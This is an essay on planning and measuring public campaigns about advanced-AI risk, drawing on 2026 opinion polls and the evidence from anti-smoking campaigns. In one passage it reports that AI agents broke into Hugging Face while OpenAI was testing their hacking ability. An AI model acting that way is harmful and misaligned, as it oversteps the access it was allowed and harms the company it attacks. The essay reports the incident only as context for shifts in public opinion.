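# Designing and evaluating public campaigns about the risks of advanced AI

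## What these campaigns are and what the public already thinks

A public communication campaign is an organised attempt to inform or influence a large audience within a limited time, through coordinated messages in several media. Anti-smoking advertising is a familiar example. Lobbyists, by contrast, speak directly to legislators and officials, and seldom need the public to hear them. News coverage reaches the public, but editors decide what appears and how it is worded, whereas a campaign's sponsor writes the message and either pays for the space or persuades someone to donate it. The three overlap in practice. An advertisement may ask viewers to write to their senator, and many people may learn of a campaign's message only from a newspaper story.

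The non-profits Future of Life Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and Center for AI Safety now run campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. Much of their material concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Much of it also concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The aspect that a message puts first is called its frame. A group that fears extinction may frame its message around jobs or children instead, because it expects more people to listen.

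### From exposure to action

Many steps separate an advertisement from a change in the law, and a campaign can fail at any of them. A person has to come across the message (exposure), notice it (attention), remember it (recall), grasp what it claims (understanding) and think the claim true (belief). Belief may not lead to worry (concern), and a worried person may still care more about the rent (salience). Salience is how important people rank an issue relative to others, which differs from how worried they say they are when a pollster raises it. The person then has to support a particular policy (support) and finally do something about it (action), such as signing a petition or calling a legislator's office.

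Suppose a group buys advertising in a town of 8,000 adults. Half of them see the advertisement, half of those still remember it a week later, and half of the people who remember it can say correctly what it claimed. That leaves 1,000 people, or one in eight. The losses multiply because each step can only work on the people who got through the one before. If each of the nine steps lost half of the remaining people, about 16 of the 8,000 adults would act.

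Raising any one of the three rates in the example from a half to three quarters lifts the final number from 1,000 to 1,500. A campaign should therefore spend its money on whichever step is cheapest to improve. That may not be exposure, even though exposure is the most obvious thing an advertising budget buys.

People do not always move along the chain in order. Some forget an advertisement but keep the opinion it gave them. Others support a policy because their party does, and find reasons later. The number of people at the end of the chain also doesn't measure what the campaign achieved, since some of the 1,000 will have known and believed the claim before the campaign began. In late 2026, public opinion on AI looks very different at different links in the chain.

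### Belief and concern in late 2026

The most recent polls followed two widely discussed events. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to the newsletter thezvi, a legal advocacy group has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, California's attorney general has served the company with an investigative subpoena, and senators raised the incident at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in its article *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

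General concern about AI was widespread well before either event. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation that runs its polls on its own account, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The latest reading, in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), comes from 3,488 adults in late June: 52 percent felt more concerned than excited, and 9 percent the reverse. The yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) put the concerned share at 37 percent in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 52 in 2023, and it has stayed within two points of that level ever since. So the jump came in the first year of ChatGPT, and three further years of public warnings left the total where it was. (Where it would have stood without them, nobody can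 tell from a trend line.)

Overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Democrats became the more concerned party in 2025. At about that time, in October, a small study of 403 American adults (Travis M., *Study Report*, for the website Clearer Thinking) found that political leaning did not predict overall concern about AI. Travis M. hoped this would last, but by the following June Pew found a seven-point gap between the parties.

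Pew's question is about AI in daily life rather than extinction. The Clearer Thinking study shows more directly which dangers worry people. Its participants, recruited through an online platform, rated 16 possible dangers. They rated misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control highest, followed by job loss. Superintelligence was on the list but not in the top four. Neighbouring items were often too close to rank with confidence, but the top three were clearly separated from the bottom twelve. People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others (the average correlation between any two items was 0.48), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high level of concern about any one danger therefore partly reflects general unease about AI. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as high were neither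 more nor less concerned than the rest. Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for tested knowledge, but the result does not support the idea that understanding alone leads to concern.

People also worry more for the country than for themselves. In the same study, 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4 percent the other way round. Employment polls have a similar pattern. Pew found in June that 71 percent of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. But in a Gallup poll, 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). That share has risen seven points in a year, so the danger may be starting to feel more personal, but it is still far below the share of adults who expect fewer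 jobs.

Majorities now agree in some sense with the gravest claim, that AI could end humanity. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, days after Coxon's resignation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported the main result, that 63 percent say AI could destroy humanity one day. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), from a conservative outlet, gives the breakdown: 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. If seeing a moderate risk doesn't count as being worried, the worried share is 37 percent.

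In October, Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that supports strong AI regulation, and the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released a joint survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams, 65, 61 and 60 percent in the three states agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity, including a majority of Republicans in each. In posts that thezvi reproduced, David Shor, a pollster who works with Democrats, reported that 64 percent of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose such a threat.

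The sponsor seems to have mattered little on this item, since a news outlet, an advocacy group and a party pollster all got results between 60 and 65 percent. Advocacy groups' polls still deserve some suspicion in general, because the groups choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. All three questions used soft wording. "Could", "eventually" and "somewhat likely" let people agree when they have hardly thought about the matter, and their agreement is no evidence that they could explain how AI might threaten anyone's survival. In the terms of the chain, far more people may believe the claim than understand it.

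### Support for policy, and salience

Support for holding AI back is about as broad. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in October that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, while 27 percent think the pace is about right. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* adds that about 8 in 10 consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly the same share say this about protecting workers, which suggests that campaigns about control and jobs would start with similar levels of public support.

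Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and strategic communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence at the end of September. It defined the term for them as AI that can outdo people at almost any task, such as research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building such systems and 61 percent believed humans would keep little or no control over them. Mousicos presents the survey as the firm's own work, but the firm has a history with the campaigners. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults.

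Two polls taken within weeks of each other show how much the wording of a policy question can change the answer. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence outright; 68 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent did not know. Likely causes of the difference are the description of the bill, which promised that the pause would be temporary and end with a regulator in place, and the much larger share of undecided people in Politico's sample. The populations also differed, since Data for Progress surveyed likely voters and Politico surveyed all adults. Events do not explain the difference, because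 Data for Progress published its higher figure the day after Coxon resigned and had presumably finished its interviews before the news broke. A campaign that quotes the 68 percent as the public's settled view would be claiming too much.

Despite all this concern and support, AI has so far been only a modest factor in how Americans vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44 percent of registered voters call AI very important to their vote. That puts it 11th of 16 issues, a point below gun policy and far below the economy at 84 percent. Even these figures overstate AI's weight, because respondents could call every issue very important. AI also ranks below prices in Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), which surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September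 and 4 October. Half are very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 73 percent for the price of food and consumer goods and 74 percent for petrol and energy. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that when Reuters and Ipsos asked voters for their top issue just before the November election, 48 percent chose the cost of living.

Democratic and Republican voters differ more in how important they consider AI than in how concerned they are about it. In Pew's October figures, 54 percent of voters who back Democratic candidates call AI very important to their vote, against 34 percent of those who back Republicans. Voters in both parties do care about one local AI-related issue, the construction of data centres. Pew found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, while 8 percent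 like such leaders. Among Republicans, too, many more dislike these leaders than like them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 percent of registered voters called limiting the construction of data centres very important or the most important issue. People can oppose a nearby data centre without having any view on superintelligence, so a campaign about existential risk cannot assume that they support it.

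Salience has nonetheless risen fast. Gizmodo reported an earlier ranking that placed AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had gained more in importance over the past year than any other issue. Shor later placed it 22nd of 39, roughly level with crime. Both lists have 39 issues, which suggests that they belong to one series, and if so AI climbed seven places. The exact rank means little outside its own list (Pew has violent crime eight points ahead of AI), and thezvi, which welcomes the rise, still calls salience low. Shor wrote that salience had grown as much in a single week as in the previous year. The newsletter credits the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation with the public's new attention, which fits the timing, though no poll has isolated their effect. A group that ran advertisements that week would have found AI more salient afterwards even if its advertisements had no effect.

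## Choosing the goal: informed concern or changed behaviour

A campaign has to choose its goal first because its audience, message and measure of success all depend on it. A rise in salience is a success only if the campaign set out to raise salience. A campaign meant to help people understand how AI might become dangerous could fail even if the public came to rank the issue as more important.

Suppose a group can afford one campaign in one US state. If it wants residents to understand the danger, it should look for people who have heard little about AI, give them an explanation that takes several minutes, and later test what they know. If it wants the state's undecided senator to hear from constituents, it would do better to find the few thousand residents who already worry and give them a phone number and a reason to call this week. It should then count the calls, which a survey of knowledge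 would not measure.

Noel Brewer, a health behaviour researcher at the University of North Carolina, distinguishes three goals of risk communication in the US FDA's guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011): sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour. He sees little value in sharing information alone. The leaflet in a box of prescription drugs does this in very small type, and it meets the manufacturer's legal duty even if nobody reads it.

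Brewer thinks changing beliefs is the right goal when no single course of action suits everyone. His example is a man whose blood test suggested possible prostate cancer. Doctors did not know which treatment was best, so the man needed to know the risks and benefits of each option to choose according to his own values. When experts know what people should do, the right goal is to change behaviour. Cervical screening saves lives, for example, so health agencies should simply tell eligible women to get screened.

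Advanced AI looks more like the prostate case when we consider how widely experts disagree about the danger and the remedy. Campaigners who are convinced that the world needs a pause see it as closer to cervical screening. Much of the dispute over whether to inform people or mobilise them stems from this difference in view.

### What one person can do

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of disease whatever other smokers do, so anti-smoking campaigns can use attempts to quit as a measure of success. But almost no private act lowers the risk from AI. Someone who gives up chatbots is as exposed to a dangerous system as someone who uses them every day. A few people can change jobs to work on the problem, as the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours would like them to. Everyone else can take civic action: talking to friends and colleagues, posting, signing a petition, voting or contacting a legislator.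 *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, adds that customers, workers and investors have leverage over AI companies. That leverage, like civic action, requires large numbers of people.

If a campaign persuades 1 percent of smokers to quit for good, it achieves roughly 1 percent of the benefit of everyone quitting. The effect of letters to a senator isn't proportional in this way, because a hundred letters may change nothing or may decide a vote that affects the whole country. The letter writer also makes all the effort but shares the benefit with everyone else, so a campaign can't appeal to self-interest as easily as an anti-smoking advertisement can.

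Brewer warns that communication alone is a weak way to change behaviour, even when the behaviour is private. He writes that tobacco taxes cut smoking more effectively than any other measure, and that much of seat-belt use is due to legal requirements. An anti-smoking campaign can therefore work alongside a tax, while a campaign for AI regulation is still trying to get the law passed.

### What informed concern requires

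Informed concern is worry based on a correct understanding of a risk, including how it could arise and how uncertain it is. Someone with informed concern about advanced AI might explain that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and that the methods for controlling such systems are unreliable. They would also know that some researchers think this could end in human extinction, that others doubt present methods will ever produce such a system, and that nobody can reliably quantify the risk.

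People's worry should also fit what they know. This is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much worry is right, so a campaign cannot pick a level such as seven out of ten and steer people towards it. It can, however, find and correct mistaken beliefs that make people worried or calm, such as the belief that nearly all experts expect extinction or that no serious researcher is concerned. After that, it has to let people decide for themselves how worried to be.

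A campaign that aims for informed concern will leave some people less worried than before. It has still succeeded with a viewer who learns the argument and the objections to it, and finds the objections stronger. A group that would count that viewer as a failure wants agreement rather than informed concern, and it should plan and measure its campaign for that goal.

### Informing rather than persuading

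Baruch Fischhoff is a psychologist who has studied how people judge risks since the 1970s. In Fleck's interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), he recalls that companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology asked him and his colleagues for help. The companies thought people feared their technologies because they did not understand them. Many who warn about AI also blame a lack of understanding, but they think people would be more afraid if they understood the technology.

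In 1995 Fischhoff published a half-joking list of the stages risk communication had gone through. Experts first thought it was enough to get the numbers right, then to tell people the numbers, then to explain them. Later they compared the risk with others that people already accepted, argued that it was a good deal, and tried being nice. They treated the public as partners only in the last stage. Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, observe that many practitioners still work mostly in the first three stages. They would move partnership to second place, after getting the numbers right. An AI campaign that followed them would ask people what they wanted to know before deciding what to tell them. Fischhoff's best case for risk communication was "fewer, but better conflicts", so the campaign would also have to accept that an informed public may go on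 arguing.

"Five rules for evidence communication", which Michael Blastland and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, gives communicators something closer to a checklist. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise the rules:

- Inform people rather than persuade them.
- Offer balance, but not false balance.
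- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Correct misconceptions in advance.

The fourth rule is awkward for AI campaigns because estimates of the chance of extinction are judgements made without a record of past cases. A campaign that quotes one should mention this. The second rule is hard to apply, since people who disagree about the risk also disagree about how much space each side deserves.

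Candour of this kind did not reduce trust overall in two randomised trials that Kerr and colleagues ran with British adults, though communicators often fear that it will. In April 2021 they showed 1,959 people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine either a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website or a version rewritten to follow the five rules. Readers trusted the two about equally (5.28 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale). In the other trial, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power plant, and they trusted the balanced text slightly more (4.92 against 4.70). In both trials the gain in trust came mainly from readers who had started out neutral or hostile.

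But readers of the persuasive nuclear text supported the plant more, even though they trusted the text less. The researchers had not asked about support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised it or the balanced one had lowered it. They found no such difference in intentions to get vaccinated. Both trials used messages in favour of a technology, and a warning might work differently. Still, an AI group that chooses to inform should expect more trust from sceptics and perhaps less support for its policy.

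Leaving out the uncertainties can damage trust later. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about vaccines. About a third said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical, and most of these thought that key information had been missing. People are not always right about what changed their minds, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. But it suggests that a campaign that hides doubts may lose the people it most needs to convince.

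Kerr and colleagues point out that a message could both inform people and ask them to act, by giving all the information the rules call for and ending with an open recommendation. They did not test such a message, but it is the obvious one to try for a group that wants both understanding and action.

### The case for mobilisation

80,000 Hours argues that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the problem is that they don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Politicians fear being blamed for a disaster, especially one they had a clear chance to prevent, so governments would act if voters cared enough and politicians knew it.

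The argument also depends on the claim that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence with little difficulty if this were the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few thousand people have the skills to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in buildings at known locations. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew's October poll. On this view, another advertisement persuading people that AI is dangerous would add little, and the money should go into making worried people care more and say so.

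Organised opponents make this more urgent. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that Congress will legislate on AI and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result.

AI policy has shifted at least once while salience was low. In 2025 the US Senate struck down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws with 99 votes. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits genuine popular opposition, which reached the Senate through the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. So widely shared opinion can affect policy without being intense, if someone influential takes it up. But blocking a bill is easier than passing one, and much easier than securing the treaty that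 80,000 Hours has in mind.

### Do mass campaigns help or polarise?

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an online post, leans towards talking to officials and experts instead of the public. Lobbying is quicker than changing the minds of millions, and it may keep the subject out of party politics. If one party's voters support AI safety and the other's oppose it, the opposing party becomes harder to work with, and the supporting party's other commitments start to shape AI policy. The post also notes that governments deal with biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand, and that export controls and an executive order on AI seem to have owed little to voters.

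Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, raises different objections. A movement needs a stable demand, but the useful policies keep changing. If campaigners had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, that demand would now be unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can see deaths fall and move on from seat belts to speed limits, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. People who joined out of anger at technology companies may therefore pull the movement towards other causes. Politicians may also come to see genuine public concern as manufactured by wealthy donors, and protesters' excesses may damage experts' credibility. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists.

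McCoy replies that a movement that stays out of politics will find its concerns left out of the law. The online post concedes that climate activism has arguably succeeded despite dealing mainly with a future risk, and that AI was becoming political anyway. Pew's figures support that last point, since the two parties' voters have moved apart on AI, but they don't show whether campaigns contributed. Majorities of Republicans in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio still agree that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so the parties are not yet split over whether the risk exists.

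Leicht's objections apply mostly to a movement with members and demands. A campaign that only explains the danger has no policy to go out of date and no membership for another cause to capture, although politicians may still ask who paid for it. Informing constituents may also be one way of informing officials, so campaigners don't have to choose strictly between the two. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90 percent of US congressional staff said that a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, though staff may overstate how much they listen.

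Alfour (2026), who originated ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions directly, writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI or what preventing it would take. He thinks both groups need to be told, and complains that policy organisations behave as if the obstacle were persuasion. His claim that most laypeople have never heard of the risk is hard to reconcile with polls in which over 60 percent agree that AI could end humanity, unless many respondents are agreeing with an idea that nobody has explained to them.

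### Leading with jobs or children

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main worry but that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". The side roads are children, jobs and data centres. McCoy traces such issues to a single cause, a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, makes the tactical case that near, concrete harms move people to act and extinction does not. Message tests give conflicting results on how far that is true.

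The objection is that this is a bait and switch. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, call it manipulative to withhold important information to direct people's choices. A mother who joins a campaign about chatbots and children, and later learns that its sponsor mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, may well feel used. She may then discount what the sponsor told her about chatbots too. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Fischhoff for the point that people reject facts they think someone has filtered to manipulate them.

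Defenders can answer that every message has to start with some concern. A doctor who urges a patient to quit smoking by mentioning the price of cigarettes has not lied about cancer. Likewise, if AI threatens jobs, that threat is still real even if the person describing it fears something worse.

That answer works when the sponsor believes what it says about jobs, would support measures that protect them, and states its larger worry where anyone who looks will find it. It fails when the proposed policy would not do what the advertisement implies. Suppose a group asks warehouse workers to support a ban on superintelligence in order to save their jobs, when the systems replacing them are already on sale. The advertisement would mislead the workers even if every sentence in it were true, because the ban would not stop those systems from replacing them.

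Indirect frames also have practical drawbacks. Leicht fears that a coalition covering everyone's concerns will drop extinction when bargaining starts. 80,000 Hours advises people whose real worry is extinction to say so when they contact a representative, so that the office does not file the letter under general complaints about AI. An advertisement about jobs, however honest, cannot produce informed concern about extinction. It suits a group that wants to build a coalition, provided the group does not later report its supporters as people who worry about superintelligence.

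### Frightening people about a contested risk

Oxman and colleagues, writing about health authorities, argue that persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is larger and people's choices do more harm to others, but harder when there is more uncertainty about the recommended behaviour. The possible harm from AI is as large as any and would fall on everyone, which favours persuasion. However, experts disagree about how likely that harm is and what to do about it, which weakens the case.

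They also suggest that before trying to persuade the public, authorities should be confident that most well-informed people would accept their reasons. Whether an AI campaign passes this test depends on its claim. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly backed slowing frontier development, so a campaign arguing that the danger calls for precautions has support even inside the industry, but one telling people that they will almost certainly die does not. An advocacy group may argue more freely than a health authority, since it has no official standing and its opponents can answer it, but it has no more right to mislead.

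Accurate information can be frightening, and a campaign that softened it to spare people's feelings would also mislead them. Oxman and colleagues want people to know how serious a situation is. They object to exaggeration and to devices such as alarming words without numbers, risks without a denominator, and experts who lend authority to an unsupported claim. The sentence "Experts warn that AI could wipe us out" uses all three devices. A repaired version would have to say which experts, how many of them, how likely they think it is and how many disagree.

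Some critics worry that frightened people might turn to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written online about existential risk from AI and posted in a chat group run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. One case cannot show that warnings cause violence. Transformer argues that decades of climate activism conveyed existential stakes without the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people, and that political organising gives anger a safer outlet. A campaign can still control its own language. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted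 the words.

### Turning goals into objectives

*Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* recommends goals that are specific and testable. For a campaign, this means writing down a number, a date and the exact survey question before the first advertisement runs. The wording matters because, as Julie Downs explains in the FDA guide's chapter on evaluation, people judge their own knowledge poorly, so a survey should test it instead of asking people to rate it. She adds that vague intentions predict behaviour badly, so it is safer to ask what people have done than what they would be willing to do.

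The table below describes a hypothetical campaign in one US state that surveys 1,000 adults in January 2027, advertises from February to May and surveys another 1,000 in June. With samples of this size, chance alone can easily produce a four-point difference between two surveys when about half of people give a certain answer, so a two-point target would be too small to measure. Smaller changes are detectable for rare acts, and a rise from 2 to 4 percent would probably be real. The group should run the same surveys in a similar state without advertising, because another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could change every figure.

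The figures are invented, except for the salience baseline, which is Pew's national result for registered voters. A real campaign would need a baseline from its own state, and would have to copy Pew's question word for word to compare the two results.

| Goal | Objective | Baseline | Target | Date | Survey question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed concern: understanding | More adults can explain the danger, the disagreement and the uncertainty | 10% | 16% | June 2027 | "How might advanced AI endanger humanity? Why do experts disagree about this? What does nobody know yet?" (Open answers; a person passes only if all three are adequate.) |
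| Informed concern: worry that fits the facts | Fewer adults believe that experts agree, in either direction | 55% | 48% | June 2027 | "Which is closest to the truth: nearly all experts expect AI to cause human extinction, nearly all experts rule it out, or experts are divided?" |
| Salience | More registered voters call AI very important to their vote | 44% | 50% | June 2027 | "How important is AI to your vote: very, somewhat, not too or not at all important?" |
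| Behaviour: talking | More adults have discussed the danger with someone they know | 20% | 26% | June 2027 | "In the past three months, have you talked with a friend, relative or colleague about the dangers of advanced AI?" |
| Behaviour: contacting legislators | More adults have contacted a representative about AI | 2% | 4% | June 2027 | "In the past three months, have you called, written to or visited an elected representative about AI?" |

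## What tobacco and health campaigns show

The hypothetical campaign in the table aimed for a rise of six percentage points in the share of adults who had recently discussed the danger. Tobacco campaigns offer the best guide to whether that is realistic. From 1967, US broadcasters had to balance cigarette commercials with airtime for anti-smoking messages, and researchers have measured the effects of such messages since then. Some later campaigns probably helped hundreds of thousands of people avoid or give up cigarettes. But an anti-drug campaign that received nearly a billion dollars may have made some teenagers more interested in marijuana.

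### Tips From Former Smokers

In March 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, began Tips From Former Smokers, the first federally funded national anti-smoking campaign. Its television advertisements showed real people describing the diseases they got from smoking. Most focused on the pain and disability of living with a disease rather than on death.

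*Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign* (McAfee, Davis and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 3,051 smokers and 2,220 non-smokers before and after the campaign's three months on air. Afterward, 78 percent of the smokers remembered at least one of the television advertisements, and the share who had recently tried to quit had risen from 31.1 to 34.8 percent. That is about one additional attempt for every 21 smokers who remembered an advertisement. Only 13.4 percent of the smokers who tried to quit were off cigarettes at follow-up. In a country with tens of millions of smokers, these rates still meant an estimated 1.64 million more attempts and 220,000 people who had stopped smoking.

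The results for non-smokers are a better guide to what an AI campaign might achieve, because the anti-smoking campaign could only change what they said to other people. The share who talked with friends and family about the dangers of smoking rose from 31.9 to 35.2 percent, and the share who recommended quitting rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percent. Conversation rose by only 3.3 points even though the campaign cost roughly $48 million and about three quarters of non-smokers remembered the advertisements, so the six-point target in the table looks ambitious.

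A survey before and after a national campaign has no comparison group, so other events in the spring of 2012 could have contributed to the rise. The CDC ran a much stronger test the next year. Advertisers measure the dose of a campaign in gross rating points, the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the average number of viewings. If 80 percent of the audience sees an advertisement twice in a week, that week's dose is 160 points. The 2013 campaign aimed to deliver about 800 points across the country. According to *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?*, the organisers then drew 67 of 190 local television markets at random and planned another 1,600 points for each of them. They left out the 20 largest markets because extra advertising there would have cost too much.

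When the campaign tripled its advertising in some markets, 38.8 percent of smokers there tried to quit, against 34.9 percent elsewhere. Among non-smokers, 43.1 percent talked with family or friends about the dangers of smoking, against 35.7 percent. The extra advertising was assigned at random, so differences between the markets are unlikely to explain these results. The trial had no comparison group for the first 800 points of advertising, since every market received them. The gap in quit attempts was much larger among African American smokers (50.9 percent against 31.8), but this may have been partly chance. A larger analysis of four years of the campaign found no significant difference between racial groups in the effect of extra advertising.

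That larger analysis, *Association Between Media Doses of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* by Davis, Patel and colleagues, combined seven surveys from 2012 to 2015 with the number of rating points in each respondent's market over the previous three months. Using a fitted curve, it estimated that 33.3 percent of smokers would have tried to quit in a quarter with no advertising, compared with 37.6 percent at 1,000 rating points, 39.5 percent at 2,000 and 40.9 percent at 3,000. The first thousand rating points therefore added 4.3 percentage points, and the third thousand only 1.4. The same curve implies that going from 800 to 2,400 rating points, as the trial did, would add about three percentage points. The trial found a similar increase of nearly four, but the two results are not independent because the surveys included people from the trial's markets.

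The CDC recommends 800 to 1,200 points per quarter for anti-smoking television. At 800 points, 80 percent of the audience would see an advertisement ten times in three months. Davis and colleagues sorted markets by dose and found statistically significant increases in quit attempts only at 600 points or more, with the largest increase at 800 or more. The estimates below 600 points were also positive but too small to distinguish from chance, so smaller doses may still have had an effect. Some of the variation in dose was not random, because the CDC bought extra advertising in some places where many people smoked.

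Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, estimated that an average quarter of the campaign's advertising between 2012 and 2018 raised the share of smokers trying to quit by 3.9 percentage points. Multiplying this by the number of smokers and the time on air gave 16.4 million attempts. About 7 percent of attempts lasted six months, and after allowing for relapse over the following year, they estimated that just over a million people had quit. Shrestha, Davis and colleagues, in *Cost Effectiveness of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign*, also subtracted those who would relapse later in life, which left 642,200 people, or one for every 26 attempts. An AI group will likewise always collect more petition signatures than lasting supporters, and will be tempted to report the larger number.

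The seven years of Tips cost $490 million, including $44.4 million (9 percent) for evaluation. That spending alone comes to about $760 for each person who quit for life and $610 for each year of life gained. Shrestha and colleagues also included the cost of treatment to help people quit and the medical care that former smokers would no longer need, and calculated a net saving of $7.3 billion. They did not include the medical costs of living longer, so the true saving is probably smaller. *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the First Federally Funded Antismoking Campaign* (2015) gives $393 per year of life for the 2012 campaign alone, but it did not discount future years, so that figure is not comparable with the $610. An AI group cannot calculate a cost per year of life gained, because nobody knows how letters to senators affect that number, but it can calculate the cost of each additional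 letter.

Staff at the CDC, which ran Tips, and at RTI International, a research institute that the CDC paid, wrote most of these evaluations. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) found the same link between dose and quit attempts in a separate federal health survey, but it also came from RTI and CDC staff. The random assignment of markets in 2013 is a better safeguard against bias, because it gives evaluators who hope for a good result less room to choose a favorable comparison.

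### Campaigns for teenagers

In 1998 the five largest US cigarette manufacturers settled with the attorneys general of 46 states. Part of the settlement money funded the creation of the American Legacy Foundation, a non-profit now called Truth Initiative. In 2000 the foundation launched "truth", a national campaign for 12- to 17-year-olds. The settlement had also made internal industry documents public, and the campaign used them to show how tobacco companies manipulated their customers. The tobacco company Philip Morris was running its own youth campaign with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke."

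Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young people over several years to compare the "truth" and "Think. Don't Smoke" campaigns. Those who remembered "truth" came to agree more with anti-smoking beliefs, had less intention of smoking and were less likely to start. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" had more intention of smoking soon, although they were no more likely to start. One of the four researchers worked for the foundation behind "truth". Memory is also a weak measure of exposure, since teenagers who already dislike tobacco companies may better remember advertisements that attack those companies.

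Other evidence for "truth" does not have the second problem. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, used a long-running national survey of school students and linked larger doses of the advertising to lower smoking rates. The review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* describes a study that followed adolescents from 1997 to 2004 and estimated that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 people from starting to smoke. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* presents this upper estimate as "more than 450,000".

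The campaigns against the industry also changed what people thought of it. The same review reports that young adults in states with aggressive campaigns had twice the odds of believing that cigarette companies deny that nicotine is addictive, and 1.6 times the odds of believing that they lie. People who held such beliefs tended to have progressed less far toward regular smoking, although not smoking may have led some of them to dislike the companies.

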